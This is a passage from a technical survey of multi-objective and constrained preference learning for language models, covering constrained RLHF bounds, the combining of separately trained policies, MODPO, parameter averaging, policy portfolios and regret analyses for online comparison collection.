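Their algorithm turns the constraint into a weight $\lambda\ge0$ on $r_2$ and finds that weight itself, so the developer does not have to guess it. For a given $\lambda$, it computes the best KL-penalised policy for the learned version of the reward $r_1+\lambda r_2$. It then raises $\lambda$ if the policy's estimated $V_2$ is below the threshold and lowers $\lambda$ if the estimate is above it.

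Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the largest errors in the two rewards, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Latham and Moharrami prove in Theorem 2 that after $T$ steps

$$J_{\min}-V_2(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon_2+O(1/T), \qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \le \min\Big\{2\varepsilon_1,\frac{\varepsilon_1^2}{2\beta}\Big\}+R\,\varepsilon_2,$$

where $J$ is the penalised objective and $R$ is an upper limit on the multiplier. The first inequality bounds the violation of the constraint. It holds because the learned policy satisfies the constraint under a reward that is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_2$.

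In the second inequality, which bounds the loss, the error in the first reward enters quadratically, as it does without a constraint. The error in the second reward enters linearly because it effectively moves the threshold, and each unit of movement changes the objective by about $\lambda$. With a KL penalty of fixed $\beta$, the bound on the loss therefore no longer falls like $1/n$ but like $1/\sqrt n$.

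Suppose two responses have rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reference policy is uniform, $\beta=0.5$ and $J_{\min}=0.4$. The best policy gives the second response 40% of the time, and the constraint's multiplier is 0.80. If the learned second reward for the second response is 1.05 instead of 1, the learned policy gives that response only 38% of the time. It misses the threshold by 0.019 and gains 0.015 on the objective, so its loss is negative. If the learned reward is 0.95, the policy exceeds the threshold and loses 0.017 on the objective. The loss is therefore meaningful only together with the constraint violation.

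A constraint also needs a zero point for the second reward, because adding a constant to that reward changes no comparison but can change whether a policy meets $J_{\min}$. Latham and Moharrami point out that requiring an improvement over the reference policy avoids this problem, though it is a different constraint.

To guarantee that the policy meets the threshold $J_{\min}$, the developer can use the higher threshold $J_{\min}+\varepsilon_2$ in the optimisation. By Theorem 3, the policy then satisfies the true constraint whenever the confidence bounds hold, but the $R\varepsilon_2$ term in the loss bound doubles to $2R\varepsilon_2$. In the example with exact rewards, raising the threshold to 0.45 increases the loss by 0.042. The method may return no policy if none is certain to meet the higher threshold, but this does not happen if some policy exceeds the original threshold by more than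 $2\varepsilon_2$.

In simulations with 100 prompts, 10 responses and known true rewards, both the loss and the violation fell towards zero as the number of comparisons rose to 3,000. Latham and Moharrami also used about 74,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They maximised safety while requiring 70% of the possible improvement in estimated helpfulness. The shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.239 under the reference policy to 0.0006, and was zero on test data. But they measured the shortfall with the learned reward, so the result shows that the optimisation worked, not that $\varepsilon_2$ was small. The fitted reward parameters had a length of about 116, for which the general bound on $\varepsilon_2$ is uninformative.

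With $m$ objectives, of which $m-1$ have thresholds, the exact solution of the learned problem violates each constraint $i$ by at most $\varepsilon_i$. The linear part of the loss bound becomes $\sum_{i\ge2}\lambda_i\varepsilon_i$, which need not grow with $m$. If some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin of at least $\rho_0$, the multipliers $\lambda_i$ sum to at most that policy's shortfall on the main objective divided by $\rho_0$. If the margin and shortfall are fixed, the bound depends on $m$ only through the logarithm in the confidence bounds. But conflicting thresholds reduce the margin. If the only responses have values of (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two constrained objectives, raising both thresholds from 0.4 to 0.49 cuts the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 and makes the limit on the multipliers ten times as large.

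## Combining separately trained policies

A developer who trains on a weighted sum of rewards has to train again whenever the weights change. The alternative is to train one policy for each objective and combine the finished policies. With a KL penalty, they can be combined exactly. In practice, each policy has its own training error, and these errors can matter more in the combined policy than in the separate ones.

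### The product of policies

Let $p_i$ be the best policy for objective $i$ alone, so that $p_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$. Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^m p_i^{\,w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\sum_i w_i}\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{i=1}^m w_i r_i\Big) \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_w/\beta).$$

The last step holds because the weights add up to 1. The normalised product is therefore $\pi^*_\beta$, the best policy for the weighted sum. Shi and colleagues base their decoding method on this formula, and Xiong and Singh use that method in the practical version of their projection procedure.

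In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose again that the reference policy is uniform, $\beta = 0.5$ and the weights are equal.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the first objective | 0.631 | 0.284 | 0.085 |
| Best for the second objective | 0.085 | 0.284 | 0.631 |
| Normalised product | 0.310 | 0.379 | 0.310 |
| Even mixture | 0.358 | 0.284 | 0.358 |

The product favours B because both policies give it a moderate probability, although neither policy favours B on its own. An even mixture, which picks one of the two policies at random for each response, favours A and C and loses 0.010 in the penalised objective.

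The formula requires all the policies to share one reference policy and one $\beta$. If policy $i$ has its own penalty weight $\beta_i$, its exponent becomes $w_i\beta_i/\beta$, and the product also includes the reference policy, with an exponent that makes all the exponents sum to 1. The same correction applies to unweighted sums, so for two objectives with weights of 1, the best policy is proportional to $p_1p_2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

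The penalty is essential because without it, the first policy always answers A and the second always answers C. They would do the same if B were worthless on both objectives, so no rule for combining them can identify B as the best compromise. Shi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for penalties that allow a policy to give a response zero probability, such as the $\chi^2$ penalty on its own. With the combined KL and $\chi^2$ penalty of Huang and colleagues, an exact combination exists, but it is no longer a simple product.

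### Errors in the separate policies

Let $\hat\pi_i$ be the policy that training actually produces for objective $i$, and $\hat\pi_w$ the normalised product of these policies. Theorem 4 of Shi and colleagues makes two assumptions for every prompt:

- $|\log\hat\pi_i - \log p_i| \le L$ for every objective and response,
- $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\hat\pi_i) \le C$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|p_i) \le C$ for every objective.

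The loss of $\hat\pi_w$ is then at most $2e^CL$. The theorem divides the objective by $\beta$, so in the units of the penalised objective the bound is $2\beta e^CL$.

The variance formula for the loss gives a smaller bound from the first assumption alone. A policy that can produce the same responses as the reference policy is the exact optimum for some reward, namely $\beta\log(\hat\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The product is therefore the exact optimum for the weighted sum of these implied rewards. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the error in that sum is

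$$\Delta = \beta\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\big(\log\hat\pi_i - \log p_i\big),$$

which is at most $\beta L$ in absolute value. Its variance is at most $\beta^2L^2$, and so

$$J_{w,\beta}(\pi^*_\beta) - J_{w,\beta}(\hat\pi_w) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)}{2\beta} \le \frac{\beta L^2}{2}.$$

The ordinary $2\varepsilon$ bound also applies and gives $2\beta L$, which is smaller than the variance bound when $L > 4$. Theorem 4 never improves on the better of these two bounds, because $e^C$ is at least 1. With $L = 0.1$, $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, Theorem 4 gives 0.27, compared with 0.0025 from the variance formula.

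The difference comes from two steps in the proof of Theorem 4. The divergence between the two products is the sum of an average error in the log-probabilities and a difference between the logarithms of the normalising sums. For small errors these nearly cancel, which makes the loss quadratic, but the proof bounds each separately and adds the bounds. The factor $e^C$ arises because the proof replaces a geometric mean of policies with an arithmetic mean, then divides by a normalising sum that may be as small as $e^{-C}$. This replacement is not valid as written, because the mean is multiplied by a quantity that can be negative. It is also unnecessary, because the normalised product is a probability distribution, so the average under it of a quantity that never exceeds $L$ is at most $L$. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because the stronger bound implies it.

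The assumption on $L$ is hard to satisfy for long responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so errors of 0.01 per token in the same direction add up to 2 over 200 tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is then 0.2.

A good policy for each objective does not guarantee a small $L$ either. In the example with A, B and C at $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for each single objective produces B 1.8% of the time, while the best policy for equal weights produces it 58% of the time. Suppose training leaves each single-objective policy with one tenth of the correct probability for B. Each loses only 0.0012 on its own objective, but their product produces B 12% of the time and loses 0.046. Training on the summed reward would make this mistake less likely, because the policy would produce B often and training could correct its probability.

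If each $\hat\pi_i$ is the exact optimum for its learned reward, the product is the same policy that exact training on the weighted sum of the learned rewards would give. The bound for errors in the reward models is therefore again $\big(\sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i\big)^2/(2\beta)$, and training the policies separately doesn't increase the loss from having finitely many comparisons.

The formula also allows negative weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. But negative weights multiply $L$ by $\sum_i|w_i|$, which is 9 for weights of 5 and −4, so the quadratic bound becomes 81 times as large. Shi and colleagues used these weights to push a model away from harmlessness. Its harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, but it still wrote intelligible text.

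### Decoding one token at a time

The product applies to whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. The decoding method multiplies the policies' next-token probabilities, which is equivalent to averaging their logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. This can give a different distribution from the product over whole responses. Suppose two policies each begin with the word $a$ or $b$ with equal probability. After $b$ they agree, but after $a$ the first policy continues with $c$ 99% of the time and $d$ 1% of the time, and the second does the reverse. With equal weights, the product over whole responses begins with $a$ only 17% of the time, because the policies disagree about what follows it, while the product of next-token probabilities begins with $a$ 50% of the time.

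Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may reduce performance. Their method also searches for a high-scoring response instead of sampling from the product, so neither bound applies to it directly.

In experiments with Llama 2, the method usually matched or beat training on the summed reward when summarising Reddit posts, but fell behind when balancing harmlessness and humour. It can also combine models of different sizes if they share a tokenizer, although the theory does not cover models without a common reference policy. A combination of three models of different sizes, with a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, the combination scored 22.0, below all three of its components.

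### Direct preference optimisation with several objectives

A policy trained with DPO is also a reward model, since its implied reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is a maximum likelihood estimate from the comparisons. A developer can therefore train one DPO policy for each objective and multiply the policies together. If the policies can represent the same rewards as ordinary reward models, they have the same estimation errors.

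Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, propose a different extension, multi-objective DPO (MODPO). It trains a policy for the weighted sum on comparisons for one objective, $k$, and uses fixed reward models $\hat r_i$ for the others. The starting point is the definition of the weighted sum, solved for $r_k$:

$$r_k = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big(r_w - \sum_{i\ne k} w_i r_i\Big).$$

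MODPO replaces $r_w$ with the policy's implied reward and each $r_i$ with $\hat r_i$. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ on objective $k$ is then

$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} - \sum_{i\ne k}w_i\big(\hat r_i(x,y_1)-\hat r_i(x,y_2)\big)\right]\right),$$

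and training looks for the policy that makes the observed labels most probable.

With unlimited comparisons that cover all responses, a sufficiently flexible policy predicts the labels perfectly. Its implied reward is then $w_kr_k + \sum_{i\ne k}w_i\hat r_i$, so the error that remains is

$$\Delta = \sum_{i\ne k} w_i\,(\hat r_i - r_i).$$

The fixed models' errors pass in full to the policy, and further comparisons on objective $k$ cannot reduce them. Dividing by $w_k$ does not magnify these errors, because the policy's implied reward is also divided by $w_k$.

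The earlier responses A and B have gaps of +1 on helpfulness and −0.8 on harmlessness, so their weighted gap is +0.1 with equal weights. If the fixed harmlessness model estimates the harmlessness gap as −1.1, MODPO learns a weighted gap of −0.05, however many helpfulness comparisons it uses. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the learned policy gives A 38% of the time instead of 73%, which lowers the KL-regularised objective by 0.027.

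MODPO also has a stricter coverage requirement than training on the summed reward. The fixed models affect the policy only through the responses in the comparisons for objective $k$. If objective $k$ is helpfulness and its comparisons include no dangerous prompts, even a perfect harmlessness model provides no direct training signal on such prompts. Training on the summed reward avoids this problem because it scores the responses that the policy produces. The safety experiments of Zhou and colleagues could not reveal the difference because their dataset has labels for both objectives on the same pairs.

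Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matched or outperformed earlier methods while using about a third of the computation needed to train on summed rewards. A developer using MODPO can reuse the fixed reward models for every weighting but must train a new policy each time. In Shi and colleagues' safety experiment, product decoding performed slightly worse than MODPO but needed no retraining when the weights changed.

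### Averaging the parameters

Product decoding has to run all $m$ models for every token. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoid this by averaging the parameters of the separately trained networks, $\theta = \sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$, where the coefficients $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The result is a single network of the original size, and the developer can change the coefficients without further training.

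The method rests on two hypotheses. The first is that the averaged network scores at least $\sum_i\lambda_i V_k(\theta_i)$ on every objective $k$, where $V_k(\theta_i)$ is network $i$'s value on that objective. This guarantees only that averaging does at least as well as picking network $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$ for each prompt. The second is that the averaged networks include a policy for every point on the Pareto front. If so, each weighted sum of the rewards has an average that is optimal for it, though the averaging coefficients may differ from the reward weights.

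Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are all quadratic functions of the parameters with the same principal directions of curvature. They argue that a quadratic approximation is reasonable if the networks start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it.

Even in this setting, the best parameters may not be an average of the separately trained ones. Suppose the two objectives are best at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The first reward is $-\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+4\theta_2^2)$, and the second is $-\tfrac12\big(4(1-\theta_1)^2+(1-\theta_2)^2\big)$. With equal weights, the best parameters are $(0.8, 0.2)$, with a weighted reward of −0.4. The best average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with −0.625. If each reward had the same curvature in every direction, the best parameters would always be an average, with each coefficient proportional to the reward's weight times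 its curvature.

Shi and colleagues prove that the second hypothesis can also fail for networks trained with a KL penalty. Their example has a two-layer network and three responses, each worth 1 on a different objective. Because averaging affects both layers, averaging with coefficients $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3$ gives the logits $(\lambda_1^2,\lambda_2^2,\lambda_3^2)$. For weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 and $\beta=1$, the best policy needs logits that rise in steps of 1/3, and no coefficients that add up to 1 produce them. However, setting the coefficients equal to the weights loses only about 0.005, compared with 0.037 for the reference policy.

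Averaging parameters can fail badly because different parameters can define the same network. Reversing the signs of two matrices in an attention layer can leave the network's output unchanged, but an equal average of the original and reversed matrices is zero. A shared starting point makes such a mismatch unlikely. If the networks differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters averages their logits, which gives the same next-token probabilities as product decoding.

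The bound for products depends only on the errors in the policies. No theorem for parameter averaging matches it, and the evidence for averaging is mainly experimental. Rame and colleagues tested averaging on summarisation by measuring how far each method's set of policies fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for training on summed rewards. In a test by Shi and colleagues with three equally weighted objectives, product decoding achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging.

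### How many policies are enough

A developer can also train for a few well-chosen weightings and offer only those policies. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, call such a set a portfolio and prove how large it has to be. For any $\mu$ and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, their algorithm returns at most

$$m\Big(2+\frac6\mu\log\frac1\alpha\Big)^{m-1}$$

policies. For every set of weights $w$, at least one of them satisfies

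$$J_{w,\beta}(\pi) \ge (1-2\mu)\,J_{w,\beta}(\pi^*_\beta) - 3m\alpha R_{\max} - 2\mu f_{\max}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible sum of the absolute values on the $m$ objectives, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest penalty of any policy under consideration. The theorem assumes that the best penalised value is never negative.

The proof builds a grid of weightings and shows that a policy trained for one weighting is nearly optimal for similar ones. The algorithm uses the policies it already has to bound the best achievable value at other weightings, and trains a new policy only where the existing ones may fall short, rather than at every grid point. At the end, it removes redundant policies.

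The theoretical limit on portfolio size is far larger than any portfolio in the experiments. With $\mu = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit is 1,109 policies for two objectives and more than 600 million for four.

| Task | Objectives | Weightings in the grid | Policies obtained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
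| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

These portfolios generally had a smaller worst-case loss than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. For HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, Kim and colleagues selected four of 19 reward dimensions. The portfolio's performance declined only moderately when they tested it on weightings of all 19. They also prove that the size limit grows polynomially with $m$ if only a fixed number of objectives can have positive weight at once.

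Their theorem covers any bounded penalty, so it does not use the smoothness that a KL penalty provides. The variance formula does, if we treat the wrong weights as an error in the reward. Suppose the policy is optimal for weights $w$ but the user's weights are $v$, and each reward lies between 0 and $B$. The errors on a prompt then differ by at most $B\sum_i|w_i-v_i|$, so the loss is at most

$$\frac{B^2}{8\beta}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m|w_i-v_i|\Big)^2.$$

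For two objectives, a developer can divide the range of weights into $K$ equal intervals and train one policy for the midpoint of each. The loss is then at most $B^2/(8\beta K^2)$. With $B=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, five policies guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 for every weighting, whereas the linear bound, $B/K$, would require 100 policies for the same guarantee. The advantage over the linear bound shrinks as $\beta$ falls, and the number of policies still grows exponentially with the number of objectives, $m$, if the developer covers all weightings evenly.

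In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) train $K$ policies jointly to maximise the volume of the value space that they together dominate. Their theorem bounds only the error from estimating this volume on a small batch of data, so it does not guarantee a good policy for each weighting of the objectives.

Imperfect training adds to the loss from using a portfolio. Kim and colleagues prove that if each policy falls short of the best one for its weights by at most a given amount, the portfolio's bound rises by at most that amount. Errors in the reward models also add to the loss. If the developer builds the whole portfolio with learned rewards, its guarantee holds for those rewards, and converting it to the true rewards adds at most $2\sum_i v_i\varepsilon_i$ for a user with weights $v$.

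In the quadratic bound, the two sources of error add up before squaring:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{1}{8\beta}\Big(B\sum_{i=1}^m|w_i-v_i| + 2\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\varepsilon_i\Big)^2.$$

Suppose there are five policies, $B=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and the reward error is 0.1 on each of two objectives. The limited number of policies and the reward error would each give a bound of 0.01 alone, but together they give 0.04. Using ten policies lowers the bound to 0.0225, but adding policies cannot bring it below 0.01 unless the reward models improve.

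## Regret when comparisons are collected during training

The bounds for a fixed dataset depend on how well the data cover the best policy or the reference policy. A learner that collects comparisons during training can fill gaps in coverage by producing responses whose quality is uncertain and having annotators compare them. Some of these responses are bad, and regret measures how far they fall short of the best policy's responses.

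### From regret to the loss of one policy

A regret of at most $c\sqrt T$ means an average loss of at most $c/\sqrt T$ per round. An equal-weight mixture of the $T$ policies loses no more than this average, even with a KL penalty, because KL divergence is convex. With $c=20$, the mixture loses at most 0.2 after 10,000 rounds and 0.02 after a million. With a regret of $20\log T$, it would lose at most about 0.018 after 10,000 rounds.

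Without a KL penalty, every learner has worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt T$. If two responses differ in reward by $1/\sqrt T$, telling them apart takes on the order of $T$ comparisons. A learner therefore does little better than guess throughout, and its regret is about $\sqrt T/2$, or 50 for $T=10{,}000$. In the same example with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.5$ and a uniform reference policy, a learner that treats the two responses as equal has a total loss of 0.25, because the penalised loss is quadratic in the error.

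### Optimism step by step

An optimistic learner values each response at the highest reward that the data make plausible. For linear rewards, each round has four steps:

1. Fit the reward $\hat r_t$ to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Add a bonus to each response, $b\,\lVert\phi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\phi(x,y')]\rVert_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}$, where $\Sigma_t$ is the sum, not the average, of $zz^\top$ over the feature differences $z$ seen so far, plus a small multiple of the identity.
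3. Find the best policy for the reward with the bonus.
4. Draw one response from this policy and one from the reference policy, and ask an annotator to compare them.

In the earlier example with 990 comparisons for response A and 10 for response B, the estimated rewards were 0.5 and 0.9 and the uncertainties were 0.1 and 1. A pessimistic learner picks A in every round, so it never collects the comparisons needed to show whether B is better. An optimistic learner adds the uncertainties to the estimates, which gives 0.6 for A and 1.9 for B, and picks B. If B's true reward is 0 and its estimate soon settles there, B's uncertainty falls below 0.6 after about 18 more comparisons. The learner then returns to A, having lost about 9 in total reward.

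The proof uses the same three-term decomposition as the proof for pessimism, with the optimistic value in place of the guaranteed one. The error on the best policy is at most zero, because the optimistic value of a policy is never below its true value. Only the error on the learned policy remains, which is at most twice that policy's bonus. Regret is therefore large only when the learner produces responses whose rewards are uncertain, and comparing those responses reduces the uncertainty.

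For general reward classes, the eluder dimension $d_E$ limits how long this can go on. Take any two rewards in the class, and let $\delta_s$ be their disagreement about the reward gap in the pair from round $s$. The uncertainty in round $t$ is

$$u_t = \sup_{r_1,r_2}\frac{|\delta_t|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{s<t}\delta_s^2}},$$

and $d_E$ is the largest value that $\sum_t\min\{1,u_t^2\}$ can reach over $T$ rounds. It is of order $d\log T$ for linear rewards with $d$ features. Since the sum of the $u_t$ is at most $\sqrt{T\sum_t u_t^2}$, the regret for a class of $M$ rewards is of order $\sqrt{T\,d_E\log(MT/\delta)}$. No coverage coefficient appears.

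### Greedy sampling with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the loss in each round is proportional to $u_t^2$ instead of $u_t$, so the sum over rounds is of order $d_E\log(MT/\delta)$ and the factor $\sqrt T$ disappears. Earlier work obtained a logarithmic bound using optimism. Wu and colleagues prove one for greedy sampling, which omits the optimism bonus and deploys the best KL-penalised policy for the fitted reward.

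Without a KL penalty, a greedy learner that underrates a response after a few unlucky labels may never sample it again. A KL-penalised policy continues to sample every response that the reference policy can produce. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and an estimated gap of 1, it samples the apparently worse response 12% of the time at $\beta=0.5$, but only 0.005% at $\beta=0.1$.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the proof of their Theorem 2 gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

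$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \le \frac4\beta\, e^{2/\beta+1}\, d_E\,\log\frac{MT}{\delta}.$$

The exponential arises because the loss formula involves an intermediate policy $\pi_s$, which may be up to $e^{2/\beta}$ times as likely as the deployed policy to produce a given response. The theorem in the main text has only $e^{1/\beta}$. With 1,000 candidate rewards, $\delta=0.05$ and $d_E=10$, the bound falls below the largest possible regret of $2T$ only after about 130,000 rounds at $\beta=0.5$, and after more than ten trillion at $\beta=0.1$. The proof also divides by the slope of the logistic curve where it should divide by the slope's square, so the correct constant is about five times larger.

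The theorem does not show that comparing the learner's own responses helps. If annotators only ever compare pairs of responses from the reference policy, the bound for fixed data gives the learner a loss of order $e^{1/\beta}\log(MT/\delta)/(\beta t)$ after $t$ rounds. Summing over $T$ rounds gives a regret of order $e^{1/\beta}\log(MT/\delta)\log T/\beta$, which has a smaller exponential factor than the theorem's bound and no eluder dimension. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that, when the KL penalty is strong enough, greedy sampling has polylogarithmic regret without explicit dependence on the eluder dimension. It attributes this to the randomness of the reference policy, and finds that deliberate exploration can give a sharper guarantee when the penalty is weak.

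For example, suppose only one response is good, and the reference policy produces it once in a million times. The good response is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and $\beta=0.05$. Until the good response appears, a greedy learner has no data favouring it, and its regret grows by 0.31 per round. On average, the response first appears after about 500,000 rounds, by which time the regret is about 155,000. An optimistic learner would allow for the response having a reward of 1 and try it almost at once. But if a thousand unrelated rare responses were equally uncertain, the optimistic learner would have to try them all, and $d_E$ would be correspondingly large.

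Wu and colleagues simulated both methods with six possible responses and five-dimensional features. At $\beta=1$, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism, and their regret curves had similar shapes. Greedy sampling also converged at $\beta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.33$. These penalties are too strong to test the case in which greedy sampling should do badly. The regret also counts only the response from the learned policy. The other response in each pair comes from the reference policy, whose loss never shrinks, so the total loss over all responses shown to annotators still grows in proportion to $T$.

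*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) goes further and bounds the regret of a greedy method by a constant for all $T$, under two conditions on the class of preference models. The bound has the form

$$\Delta_{\max}\Big(1+\Big\lceil\tfrac1c\log(2N_{\text{c}})\Big\rceil+\frac{1}{e^{c}-1}\Big),$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest loss in a round, $N_{\text{c}}$ measures the size of the class, and $c$ is the rate at which comparisons rule out wrong models. For $N_{\text{c}}=1{,}000$ and $c=0.01$ it is about 860 times $\Delta_{\max}$. This does not contradict the $\sqrt T$ lower bound, whose hardest case has a reward gap that shrinks as $T$ grows. The constant-regret theorem fixes the class in advance, and its proof requires a positive separation that does not depend on $T$.

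### How coverage improves during training

As a policy improves, the comparisons between its responses become more informative. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim and colleagues analyse this effect for a version of DPO that runs in $K$ rounds. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs of responses, annotators label them, and DPO fits a new policy to the new batch.

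The policies have the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\theta^\top\phi)$, and the best penalised policy has parameters $\theta^*$ of length at most $R$. Since $\theta$ is the reward parameter divided by $\beta$, $R$ grows as $\beta$ falls. Let $C(r)$ be the coverage coefficient for the worst policy within a distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It compares the variation in features under the best policy with the variation under the policy that generates the data, and it can grow exponentially with $r$. If the current parameters are within $r_k$ of $\theta^*$, the next ones are within $r_{k+1}$, where

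$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{a}{n}\,C(r_k)$$

and $a$ collects the remaining factors. A smaller error improves coverage, which reduces the next error.

For example, suppose $C(r)=e^r$, the initial error is 10, and $n$ is just large enough to reduce it to 5. Three more batches of the same size reduce the error to 0.41, 0.041 and then 0.034. It then stays near 0.034, the limit set by the batch size. A learner that took all its comparisons from the reference policy would need a batch about 21,000 times as large to reach the same error.

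Theorem 3.2 turns this into a guarantee. If $n$ is at least of order $C(R)$, then with high probability

$$\lVert\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \max\Big\{\tilde O\Big(\frac{R^2}{n}\Big),\; R^2\eta^{2K}\Big\},$$

where $\eta<1$ is a chosen decay factor and the notation treats the dimension and the range of rewards as constants. The left-hand side also bounds $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_K\|\pi^*_\beta)$, so $\beta$ times the right-hand side bounds the penalised loss.

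The error falls exponentially with the number of rounds, but not with the number of comparisons. To bring the parameter error below $\epsilon$, the learner needs on the order of $R^2/\epsilon^2 + C(R)\log(R/\epsilon)$ comparisons in total, up to logarithmic factors, whereas a learner with fixed data from the reference policy needs $C(R)/\epsilon^2$. For $R=10$, $C(R)=22{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is about one million compared with 220 million, ignoring constants. The coverage coefficient $C(R)$ therefore no longer multiplies $1/\epsilon^2$, but the first batch must still be large enough to overcome poor coverage under the reference policy.

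The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the policy class contains the best penalised policy. The features must vary in every direction under that policy, and $C(r)$ must satisfy a mild growth condition. The constants also include a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, which Kim and colleagues treat as constant by assuming that this range is fixed.

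They also propose a way to avoid the large first batch. Half of the comparisons in each round come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover all feature directions. Two rounds of order $dR^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons are then enough, and this bound has no coverage coefficient. However, the learner has to compute this distribution for every prompt, and it may include responses that a language model would almost never write.

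### Several objectives

Xiong and Singh extend their projection method to online data. As before, the direction $v$ towards the target set supplies the weights in each round. The learner fits the $m$ rewards jointly by solving

$$\max_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m}\Big\{\max_\pi J_{v,\beta}(\pi;\theta) - \eta\sum_{i=1}^m L_i(\theta_i)\Big\},$$

where $L_i$ is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons on objective $i$ and $\eta$ is now the weight on fitting them. Among rewards that explain the comparisons almost equally well, this picks those that promise the highest achievable value, so it is optimistic without a separate bonus. Fixing the average reward under a known policy keeps the learner from raising the first term without limit by adding a constant to every reward.

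Theorem 5.4 covers consensus among $G$ groups. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the mixture $\tilde\pi_T$ of the $T$ policies satisfies

$$D(\tilde\pi_T)-D(\pi^*) \le \frac1{g}\,\mathrm{poly}\big(e^{1/\beta},e^B,m,G,d,\dots\big)\cdot\tilde O\Big(\frac1{\sqrt T}\Big).$$

Here $D$ is again the distance to the target set and $g$ is a minimum reward gap. For the power mean of the groups' distances, again with exponent $q$, Theorem 5.5 replaces $1/\sqrt T$ with $T^{-1/(2q)}$. After 10,000 rounds, this factor is 0.01 for consensus, 0.1 for $q=2$ and 0.22 for $q=3$.

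The degree of the polynomial is unspecified, so the theorems do not establish how the gap grows with the number of objectives. Even if $e^{1/\beta}$ appears only to the first power, it contributes a factor of about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

Xiong and Singh describe the algorithm as having no regret, but both theorems bound the final gap of the mixture rather than the sum of the gaps across rounds, which can be much larger. In the earlier example with a target of at least 0.5 on each objective, a learner that alternates between A and C is 0.5 away from the target in every round. Its distances add up to $T/2$ over $T$ rounds, even though the even mixture of its policies meets the target.

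### Learning the weights from what raters report

In the online method, the groups' weights are unknown. In each round, every group sees two responses, names the objective on which they seem to differ most, and gives its preference on that objective alone. The probability that a group with weights $w$ reports objective $i$ is

$$P(i) \propto \exp\big(w_i\,|r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_2)|\big).$$

How often the group reports each objective therefore depends on the responses as well as the weights. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If the responses differ by 2 on both objectives, the group reports the first objective 69% of the time. If they differ by 1 on the first and 3 on the second, it reports the first only 45% of the time. To correct for this, the learner puts its estimated rewards into the formula and chooses the weights that make the reports most probable.

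The weights are hard to infer from reports when the responses are similar. If both gaps are 0.1, the group reports the first objective 51% of the time. Xiong and Singh therefore assume that responses from the best policy and the reference policy differ by at least $g$ on average on every objective. The bound is proportional to $1/g$, so it becomes very loose if training hardly changes performance on one of the objectives.

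### Separating errors in rewards and weights

*Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms Under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2025) studies a simpler problem in which both rewards and weights are unknown. The learner chooses one of finitely many options in each round and observes a noisy numerical rating of it on each of the $m$ objectives. In the first version of the problem, the user also reveals their weights after each choice, and these vary randomly around a fixed average.

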